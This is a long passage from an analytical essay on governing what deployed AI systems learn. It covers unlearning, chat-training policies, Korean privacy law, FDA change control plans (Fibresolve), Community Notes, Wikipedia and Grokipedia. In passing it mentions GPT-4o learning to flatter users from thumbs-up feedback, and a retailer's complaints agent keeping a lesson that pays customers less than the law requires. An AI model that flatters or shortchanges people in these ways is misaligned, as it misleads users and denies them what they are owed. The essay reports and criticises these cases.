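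*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more thorough method, which suppresses the unwanted knowledge and then trains a partly reset copy of the model to imitate the result. In the paper's tests, this resisted relearning about as well as full retraining but still needed 60% to 80% as much computing. The method targeted a whole skill, such as a type of arithmetic. Removing one woman's messages to her boyfriend is a different task, and it is harder to check because much of what she wrote resembles what thousands of others wrote.

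The comparison by Han and colleagues showed that the problem persists in 2026. A provider can filter the model's answers to keep it from repeating a particular name, which may be enough to protect the person in practice. But the filter does not change the weights, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter can try to extract the name.

What happens before training therefore matters much more than any right that applies afterwards. A provider can delete users' messages on request while they are stored in readable form, but once it has trained a model on them, it may only be able to promise to leave them out of the next one.

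### Training on chats by default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

Until August 2025, Anthropic, unlike the others, did not normally train on chats from its consumer products. It then asked existing users to accept new terms and gave them until October 8 to decide. In the window announcing the terms, permission to train was already switched on. If users left it on, Anthropic could keep new and resumed chats for up to five years, instead of 30 days. Switching it off later keeps future chats out of training but does not affect models already trained. Business customers have separate terms.

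OpenAI's 2026 terms also opt out business customers, who have a contract to negotiate, by default. Personal users have to find the setting and opt out themselves.

These terms are clearer than Scatter Lab's because they name AI training as a purpose, so a user who reads them can foresee it. The user can also refuse and still use the product. The terms would probably do better under the South Korean commission's reasoning than "new service development" did. But clicking "Accept" when the permission is already switched on is not much stronger evidence of a decision than logging in. Some people who leave it on will want to help improve the model, and others will just want to close the window. A provider could tell them apart by leaving the setting blank until the user chooses. It would get less data, but the people who supplied it would have agreed to do so.

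### South Korea's new exemption

On August 20, 2026, South Korea's National Assembly passed an amendment that will let companies, with the privacy commission's approval, use personal data collected for another purpose to develop AI without asking people for consent again. It takes effect on March 9, 2027.

BKL's *NATIONAL ASSEMBLY PASSES PIPA AMENDMENT* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions. The company must have collected the data lawfully, have safeguards, and show that development would be difficult with anonymous or pseudonymised data. The project must serve the public interest, protect people's interests or bring a social benefit. The risk of unjustified harm to anyone's interests must be clearly low. The commission can attach more conditions and must publish who applied and what it reviewed. If a company breaks a condition, the commission must stop the processing.

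Lee Luda would probably have failed because Scatter Lab had collected some of the data unlawfully, had few safeguards, and used very intimate messages. A chatbot that keeps lonely people company might count as a social benefit, but the risk was not clearly low. A system that detects fraudulent phone calls from recordings would be much more likely to pass.

The exemption has a practical justification. In a notice about wider reforms, the commission describes people who face so many consent requests that they stop reading them (PIPC, 2026). It also recognises that personal data now often includes unstructured material about third parties, who are not asked to consent. A regulator can at least consider the chat partner's interests, which Scatter Lab had little reason to do.

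But the partner may still never find out, because when the commission approves a project, it can also waive certain other protections, including the duty to tell people where a company got their data. The company has to mention the use in its privacy policy, but someone who never used the service has no reason to read it. In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, 권 (2026) makes a similar point about temporary exemptions that the government had already granted for AI trials. They allowed companies to use video from a trauma ward and from delivery robots, and to analyze phone calls. Each exemption had a clear public purpose, but the patients, passers-by and people on the other end of the calls had never applied to take part.

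In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min objects that the amendment moves the decision from rules that everyone can read to the judgement of one regulator, and asks who oversees that regulator. The commission's duty to publish its reviews partly answers this, since journalists and legislators can question an approval they know about. It would help more if the commission also had to hear from a representative of the people in the data before it decides, because the applicant will always be there to argue for the project.

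The commission is still writing the details. Its draft decree of November 23, 2026 would require each company to name a person responsible for the data and to destroy it once it is no longer needed, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* (박, 2026). For training data, that point could come soon after the model is finished, and the company would then delete the messages but keep using the weights.

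## Medical devices: the regulator approves changes in advance

Orders to delete a model come after a company has trained it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, can instead approve changes to an AI device before the manufacturer makes them.

FDA authorises a device based on evidence about one version. If the manufacturer then retrains the software, that evidence no longer describes the product hospitals use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA therefore generally requires a further submission when a device on the market needs changing. A manufacturer that could improve its model every few months has to either keep applying or leave the model as it is while scanners and treatments change.

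FDA proposed a way round this in 2019, and Congress made it law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and, if FDA authorises the plan, make the changes it describes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. It also explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to a summary by two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

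### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining on new data from the same kinds of patients or accepting images from more types of scanner. The description also states how often updates will come and whether every hospital will get the same update. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

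In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release the model. The manufacturer keeps the test cases away from the model's developers and sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that change.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect matters, since each change in it had looked beneficial by itself.

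The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical alarm for intensive-care patients. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the alarm's model to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin. This could be very valuable, but the manufacturer needs a new submission before offering this feature because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

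### Fibresolve: what the maker may change

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, is one device with such a plan. It analyses CT scans of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs, and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Specialists use it alongside other evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy.

FDA first authorised Fibresolve in 2024, without a plan. FDA received Imvaria's application to add one on June 30, 2025 and cleared it on November 7, a little over four months later. The public summary from FDA (2025) lists three changes that Imvaria may make unasked:

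- It may alter the model's architecture, the way its parts are arranged.
- It may train the model on new data.
- It may add inputs such as age, sex and lung-function tests, as long as the model still uses the CT scan.

Each new version must be "non-inferior", meaning it can perform worse than the earlier one by no more than a set margin. The summary does not give the margin. It mentions update procedures, but not how Imvaria will tell clinicians that the software has changed.

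Imvaria needs a new submission for a major change in intended use, or for any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For example, researchers have found that a version of Fibresolve can also predict how likely patients are to die. Imvaria would probably need a new submission to sell it for that purpose, even if the model gained that ability through a permitted change. If Imvaria released such a change without a new submission, the device would count as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA could seize devices or ask a court to stop their sale.

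### The first update under the plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2 of Fibresolve, which combines the old model with a new one that also considers age, sex and how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. The paper, some of whose writers work for Imvaria, dates the plan to the original authorisation, but FDA's records show that Imvaria added it in 2025.

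The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom it does not flag.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
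| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The margin was 10 percentage points, so version 2 passed if

lower end of the interval for (new score − old score) > −10 points

Version 2 passed easily on both measures, but both intervals include zero, so the test does not establish that it is better. Among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for, version 2 found only one more of the 40 people with IPF.

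Ten points is a wide margin for a device that finds 41% of cases. Imvaria also had to meet the original study's endpoints, and the researchers checked that sensitivity was above 30% and specificity above 80%. However, FDA had criticised the original endpoints in its review, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. Imvaria had compared the software's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, whose strict criteria identified only 13% of the IPF cases. Those criteria also gave the panel a specificity of 96%, but Imvaria compared the software's specificity with a fixed 80% instead. FDA objected that both comparisons favoured the device. It still authorised Fibresolve, for a "small probable benefit", and the plan then applied the original standards to later versions.

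The test also used the same patients as the original study, with scans from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them makes the two versions easy to compare, but it can't show how well version 2 works on modern scans. FDA had already required Imvaria to study that question after launch.

Small losses could also add up over several updates. If each version only had to come close to the one before, five updates that each lost two percentage points of sensitivity would take Fibresolve from 41% to 31%. FDA's guidance therefore recommends comparing every new version with both the original and the one just before it. The public summary of Imvaria's plan mentions only the prior version. For version 2, the prior version is the original, so the omission won't matter until version 3.

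Imvaria trained version 2 of Fibresolve on the same group of patients as version 1, so it did not learn from use in hospitals either. The plan FDA has already approved allows new training data, which could include scans from hospitals that use Fibresolve.

### How many devices have plans, and which kind

Few manufacturers have followed Imvaria. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

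Plans can cover two kinds of device. In the first, the manufacturer retrains the model, tests it and releases a new version, as with Fibresolve. In the second, software updates the model automatically while the device is in use, which is often called continuous learning. FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but warns that they are more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on how far the updates can go. In all six invented examples in the guidance, the manufacturer tests a change before releasing it. The published count doesn't separate the two kinds, so it doesn't show whether FDA has authorised any device that learns continuously.

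Fibresolve shows why continuous learning is difficult in medicine. Training the model on a patient's case requires knowing whether the patient had IPF, and in the test group the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours because programmers react to its work almost at once. If Fibresolve were retrained that often, it would have to learn from doctors' early guesses, some of which would be based on its own results.

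### The European rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. AI that forms part of a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to check the device. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete a new assessment for any "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

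Under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be, and treats the American predetermined change control plan as the most developed model available. One assessor might accept "new training data" as a description, while another might want to know which hospitals the data will come from.

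The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, or to reduce the risk as far as possible. Fibresolve could easily create such a loop. In the thin-slice group, about four in ten of the patients whom version 2 flagged did not have IPF. If doctors accepted its result and skipped the biopsy, some of these patients would be recorded as IPF cases, and a model trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake. Imvaria could limit this by training only on diagnoses that doctors had confirmed independently, but there would be fewer of these diagnoses if doctors came to rely on the device.

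Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, they do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. For now, the EU's medical device law governs such changes, mainly through manufacturers' quality systems and the independent bodies that certify devices.

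Other countries may follow this approach. An international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how regulators could introduce such plans, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists (*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

### What advance approval costs, and who has a say

Advance approval suits Fibresolve because the device has one purpose and two possible results, and doctors eventually establish the patients' diagnoses. The manufacturer can therefore define in advance what would make a new version worse. The FDA can also question and punish the manufacturer, which makes the agency a forum in Bovens's sense. Mozilla.ai's reviewers and OpenAI's launch staff, by contrast, answer to their own companies.

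The main drawback of a plan is the work required before the first change. A manufacturer needs statisticians, clinicians and a set of reliable test cases, and it has to predict what it will want to change. Imvaria waited four months for FDA to clear its plan. If a separate submission for version 2 would have taken about as long, the plan saves review time only on later updates. This may partly explain why so few manufacturers use plans, although Dabek and colleagues did not identify the reasons.

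Patients have very little say. FDA held a public meeting in 2020 to hear from patients about AI devices in general, and anyone can comment on its guidance, but no patient takes part in approving a particular plan. Even the pass mark may be hard to find, because manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the public documents. Imvaria's 10-point margin, for example, appears in the researchers' paper but not in FDA's summary.

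The rules on notifying people of changes mostly concern clinicians. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling mention the plan and describe the changes made under it. Dabek and colleagues found that 74% of plans included a way to notify users. Of these, 70% used the labelling or instructions, which a busy doctor may not reread, and only 30% used direct correspondence.

The two versions of Fibresolve gave different results for 10 of the 300 people in the test, so a patient whose earlier scan was inconclusive might get a different result after the update. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning old scans and telling patients about important differences, but it does not require this.

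### What would carry over to a general assistant

FDA (2026) is considering how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, which can produce open-ended text. Its discussion paper would sort these devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely.

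A plan is harder to write for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. It has no single intended use, so almost any new ability could count as either an improvement or a new purpose. Its answers about a marriage or a business decision also can't be checked against anything like 300 patients with known diagnoses. A plan for GPT-4o could have limited flattery only if someone at OpenAI had thought to include that limit.

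The FDA's guidance allows local changes, such as a ventilator program that adapts to each hospital's patients, if the plan describes the conditions that justify them. ChatGPT's memory makes a local change for every user, and no regulator could test hundreds of millions of profiles. A regulator could instead test the process that writes them, for example by checking how often the software records an illness the user never had.

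A provider could still use some of the method. It could list the kinds of lessons its system may learn without separate approval, keep its test cases away from the developers, compare each version with the original as well as the latest, and block any version that fails. The retailer could do the same, with a plan that lets the complaints agent learn how to open damaged files or which greetings customers prefer, but excludes anything that affects refunds. The lawyer note would then need separate approval, however much money it saved. But no regulator approves plans for handling refunds, so the retailer would approve its own plan.

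## Community Notes and Wikipedia: contributors choose

Volunteers decide what a very large audience reads on Community Notes and Wikipedia, whereas patients have little say in the plans the FDA approves. Both volunteer systems have worked for years at a scale few AI memory systems have reached, though neither manages the lessons an AI keeps.

The social network X, then called Twitter, started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes to add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate those notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X tells its users that a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful.

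### The scoring model

An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under that rule, a large group of like-minded people could push through notes that everyone else disliked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the model that replaced it, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

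The constant μ is how readily people rate notes as helpful overall, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's viewpoint is f_n. If the two have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note's term, i_n, is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

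Every hour, the software recalculates the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is on the left or the right. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that a positive or negative sign doesn't stand for any named political camp.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that, to be published under the main model, a note still needs a helpfulness score (i_n) of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet some further conditions. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings.

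The number of ratings matters because the software penalises large values of i_n. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. For a note with k ratings,

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where r̄ is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting μ, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint product.

In an invented example, two notes each have 20 ratings, 18 "helpful" (scored 1) and two "not helpful" (scored 0). The general constant is 0.2, every rater's leniency is zero, and the raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8.

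| | Note liked by one camp | Note liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the +0.8 camp | 18, all helpful | 10, of which 9 helpful |
| Ratings from the −0.8 camp | 2, neither helpful | 10, of which 9 helpful |
| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.625 | 0 |
| Average remainder, r̄ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Note's own term, i_n | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown, if it meets the other conditions |

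The values for the first note, before the penalty, come from two equations:

1 = 0.2 + i_n + 0.8f_n

0 = 0.2 + i_n − 0.8f_n

Adding them gives an i_n of 0.30 and an f_n of 0.625. The penalty multiplies 0.30 by 20/28.97, which leaves 0.21. The old 84% rule would have recommended both notes. Under the new rule, more approval from the +0.8 group can't get the first note past the threshold, because the model attributes that approval to a shared viewpoint.

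The second note also needs enough ratings. With only 10 ratings and the same share of approval in a balanced group, its term would be 0.37 and it would have to wait for more.

Under the Community Notes model, a "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, but if the rater is so lenient that the model already expected 0.7, only 0.3 remains. That would pull a note scoring exactly 0.40 below the threshold. The model also treats new raters as neutral until it can estimate their viewpoints, so an organised group of new accounts could appear impartial. And it gives all raters equal weight when estimating a note's quality, however poor their past ratings. Goyal and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to raters with better records. On notes about widely seen posts, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

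Outsiders could find these weaknesses because X publishes the code and the ratings. No other selection system described so far is as open to inspection.

### Most notes never appear

According to Laprevotte, X shows about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. Many notes fail for lack of attention. Laprevotte identified 178,783 unpublished notes whose ratings were good enough but too few, and 44% of the older ones got no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

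The notes that do appear seem to be accurate and to reduce resharing. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note were significantly less likely to reshare the post. Later studies, which Laprevotte summarises, found that resharing fell by 45% to 62%. Medical reviewers judged about 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But by the time a note appears, the post has usually had about 80% of its engagement, so notes affect everything people read much less than they affect one post's later shares.

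A note can also disappear, since its status may change for two weeks after someone writes it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later lost that status. Often this will just mean that later raters disagreed with earlier ones, but some people organise to get notes removed. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that challenged a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and became "helpful" in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the subscribers caused the change.

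### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers run AI systems that propose notes. An AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, people's ratings determine how many notes it can propose each day. Its hit rate is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

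Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X was showing 86% more notes a day by September 2026 than just before the change. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs the program, and built the program's most productive AI writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while using 22% of the ratings.

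Miller and colleagues stress that "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X". Users do make the final decision, but the company's software heavily influences which notes they get to judge. It predicts which posts could receive a successful note, drafts notes with models trained on what raters liked before, and drops the drafts that seem likely to fail. It then checks the ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after only three. This saves volunteers' time, but some notes disappear before contributors have reached a verdict.

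Training a note writer on past approval is somewhat like training GPT-4o on thumbs-up clicks. But a note needs approval from raters who usually disagree, and they can open its sources and check them. They could still approve a false note that appeals to both sides.

Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human-written ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some people, but others may have stopped writing because the AI was faster, and the figures don't separate the two reasons.

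In an outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), X showed 13.07% of an AI writer's notes and 18.02% of the human notes, but contributors rejected 1.12% of the AI's notes as not helpful, compared with 4.13% of the human ones. The lower display rate is weak evidence that the AI's notes were worse, because they arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which the scoring model penalises.

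Human ratings have not kept up with the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that people and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. The review tiers planned for Mozilla.ai's cq would face the same pressure.

X has also tried letting contributors do more than vote on notes. In Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, SpaceXAI's Grok model drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

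### How Wikipedia's editors settle disputes

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and the change takes effect at once. Wikipedia doesn't use a score to decide what stays in an article. The software keeps every earlier version and records when it was made and by which account, so anyone can see what changed and restore the old text.

Wikipedia's written policies limit what editors may add. An article must be neutral, readers must be able to check its claims against reliable published sources, and editors may not include their own research. Editors who disagree are supposed to argue the point on the article's public talk page until they reach a consensus. An argument based on policy should count for more than a larger number of people who give no reasons.

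Editors who still cannot agree can invite the wider community to comment. An experienced, uninvolved editor then reads the discussion, decides what the consensus is and usually explains the decision in writing. Anyone who thinks that editor misread the discussion can ask others to review the decision. Serious disputes about behaviour can go to the Arbitration Committee, which is elected by editors. The committee can ban people but does not decide what articles should say.

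An editor who loses an argument can therefore still know who decided, why, and where to object. That comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because editors have to justify themselves to others who can reverse their work or restrict their accounts. The lawyer note would not last long under these rules. Other editors could ask for a published source and ask why the article leaves out what the law entitled those customers to.

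The process takes time and patience, and it favours people who know the policies well. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to CJR, but far more read it without taking part.

### The dispute over AI summaries

The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, hosts Wikipedia and develops its software, while volunteers write the articles. In June 2025 the two sides clashed over AI. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia Pulls Plug on AI Summaries After Editors Revolt* (2025) reports that the Foundation had planned a two-week trial of machine-written summaries at the top of some articles on mobile phones. Cohere's Aya model wrote the summaries, which carried a yellow "unverified" label.

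Wikipedia editors overwhelmingly objected to the AI-generated summaries. One predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. Another begged the Wikimedia Foundation not to test the feature anywhere. The Foundation then paused the experiment.

No editor had approved the summaries, as their label made clear, yet they would have appeared above text that editors had argued over for years. Readers would have had to start by trusting the least checked part of the page. But the editors spoke only for themselves, and some readers might have welcomed a short version of a difficult article. A small, labelled trial could have measured whether they did.

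The Foundation controls the software and could have gone ahead, but it stopped because it depends on people who can easily quit. Meta's employees, who signed a petition against the recording of their work, had less leverage because they needed their jobs.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete pages that a language model evidently wrote and nobody reviewed. Typical signs include references to works that do not exist and leftover phrases in which a chatbot addresses its user. In March 2026, editors prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for copy-editing one's own text and for translation.

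These rules cover how people write a text as well as whether it is right. Editors can't always tell whether a model wrote a well-sourced paragraph, so enforcement will catch careless users more often than careful ones. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, describes Wikipedia's editors as still debating how and when to use AI.

### Grokipedia: the model rules on corrections

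xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The company's Grok model writes the articles and decides whether to correct them, whereas on X, which has the same owner, people decide which notes appear.

Grokipedia readers can highlight a passage and suggest a change. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) explains that each suggestion joins a public queue, where Grok approves or rejects it. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes, far less time than an argument on a Wikipedia talk page takes.

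Grok also makes suggestions to itself, and by early 2026 these were more than three quarters of the total, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it did not obviously favour its own.

Grok gives reasons for some of its rulings. It proposed adding a statement to the page on the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the proposal, saying it would "dilute focus on notable events". A Wikipedia editor might have given the same reason, but other editors could then have disputed it and someone else could have judged the dispute. A reader who disagrees with Grok can only send it another suggestion. Grok's stated reason is also generated text and may not describe what determined the ruling.

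The public record of these rulings was unreliable. DiResta and Robertson found that a mass rewrite in March 2026 seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to. The log then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". Ten edits to the page on the actress Prunella Scales had been listed as approved, but nine later appeared as rejected, even though the article seemed to include them.

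On April 24, 2026, Grok stopped reviewing suggestions, and xAI did not announce the change. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Contributors had nobody to ask, including the most active one, who had submitted more than 8,000 corrections. One user said that someone at xAI had acknowledged the complaint but could not say when reviews would resume. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok started processing suggestions again in late September. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes a redesigned page for following edits live.

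Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him. A second article confused him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors, but he thought it gave too much space to trivial events and lacked criticism of his work. Grokipedia had found details that Wikipedia lacked, and Adair suggests that Wikipedia's editors could use AI to look for such material. Articles about one person can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that a model that missed its own mistakes when writing may be a poor judge of corrections.

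### What contributors could judge in an AI system

Community Notes and Wikipedia both work on text that anyone may read and discuss. ChatGPT's notes about a user are private, so asking strangers to rate "fears failure in major career decisions" would do more harm than leaving the note alone. It would also take many ratings. A Community Note effectively needs about 10 before it can appear on X, so the 2,050 memory entries that Dash and colleagues collected from 65 people would have needed about 20,500.

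People can't rate the lessons in a model's weights one by one. They could rate the model's replies instead, and a provider could correct the ratings for raters' viewpoints. But this correction would only remove the influence of tastes that divide people. If users across the political spectrum enjoy flattery, they would all rate flattering replies highly, and the model would still learn to flatter.

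Shared lessons are a better fit because many people can read them without exposing anyone. If the retailer asked both staff and shoppers to rate the lawyer note, and only staff liked it, it would score like the note that only one camp liked, and the retailer would not adopt it. But if only staff rated it, the software could not detect the shoppers' objection.

The same rule could also block the correction. "Always pay what the law requires" might please the shoppers but annoy managers with a refund budget. It would then fail for the same reason as the lawyer note, and the agent would carry on as before. Wikipedia's method suits this dispute better because the decision depends on which side has the better argument under a written rule, and the law provides one.

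A retailer would have difficulty finding volunteers. People correct a politician's post because they care about politics or enjoy being right in public, but few would volunteer to work on a retailer's refund notes. Even Community Notes has trouble outside its main languages. *Community Notes* (2025) found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each had no helpful note. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that low success rates may also drive writers away. A retailer could instead pay a panel of randomly chosen customers, who would represent shoppers better than volunteers do, but it would then be paying the people who judge its notes.

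Slow review does less damage if a lesson has no effect until people approve it. Community Notes holds each note until contributors approve it, while Wikipedia publishes edits first and corrects them afterwards. A 15-hour delay matters a lot for a note on a viral post, but much less for a lesson about refunds.

In both systems the host can still change the rules. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes how X treats notes saying that a post is not misleading. Contributors can write and rate these notes, but the notes can't reach "helpful" status, so X will not show them even if every rater agrees. X had some reason for this, because raters often said that such posts needed no note. But the company made the decision, and contributors can't vote to reverse it.

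Contributors' best protection is that they can object in public and leave. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, which makes objections easier to support. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) credits criticism that notes were slow with prompting a new scoring pilot in November 2025. Leaving is easier for Wikipedia's editors, because its licence lets anyone copy the articles and start again elsewhere. Grokipedia began by copying hundreds of thousands of them. People who left Community Notes could take the code and data, but their notes would no longer appear under posts on X, where people need to see them.

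## Who should hold the decision: the claims compared

The table shows who holds each part of the decision in eight deployed or proposed systems. The party that "approves" a lesson does so before it takes effect, and the party that "answers for harm" is the one a court, regulator or customer would probably question first.

| System | Proposes | Approves | Sees the record | Can appeal | Can delete | Answers for harm |
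|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | OpenAI's software | Nobody | The user, in summary | Users can correct entries, but not the criteria | The user, though the source may remain | OpenAI |
| Claude Managed Agents | Agents, and Claude during a dream | The customer's developer, if the customer wants a review | The customer's developers | No set route for people in the transcripts | The customer | Mainly the customer |
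| cq's public store | Mozilla.ai; outsiders later | Mozilla.ai's reviewers | Anyone can read the lessons | No route yet | Mozilla.ai | Probably the organisation whose agent used the lesson |
| GPT-4o and Cursor | Users, through their reactions | Nobody approves single lessons; the company releases whole versions | Nobody, because the lessons are in the weights | No formal route | The company, by retraining or replacing the model | The company |
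| Support assistant | Workers, through their chats | Nobody approves single lessons; two companies choose whose chats count most | The companies see the chats; nobody can read the lessons | A works council, where the law allows | The AI firm, by retraining | The employer |
| Lee Luda | Scatter Lab's software, from private messages | Nobody | Scatter Lab, and the regulator once it investigated | Users, to the regulator or a court | Scatter Lab, or a regulator by order | Scatter Lab |
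| Fibresolve | Imvaria | FDA approves the plan, Imvaria each version | FDA; the public sees a summary | No route for patients within the plan | Imvaria; FDA can seize devices | Imvaria |
| Community Notes and Wikipedia | Volunteers, and AI writers on X | Raters on X; nobody on Wikipedia | Anyone | On X, only through more ratings; on Wikipedia, to other editors | X's software; Wikipedia's editors | X for its rules; editors to one another |

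None of the eight requires everyone affected by a lesson to agree before it takes effect. Whoever runs the system usually holds the power to delete. Only Wikipedia lets an outsider read the record, learn the reasons for a decision, and take an objection to someone who did not make it.

### Five claims to the decision

The company that runs a system, as provider or deployer, has the most practical claim. It can test a lesson, block it, restore an earlier version and pay compensation, and people can sue it. A panel of shoppers could accept or reject the lawyer note, but it wouldn't have to pay any refunds. Kun's insistence on sanctions partly supports the company's claim, because a company can pay a penalty. But Kun also argues that market pressure and legal requirements are too weak to make today's AI products reliably accountable. A shopper who accepted half a refund can't sue over a note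 they have never heard of. The retailer could meet this objection by telling shoppers when a stored lesson has influenced an offer. It would then face a real risk of being sued, which would be a better reason to trust it with the decision.

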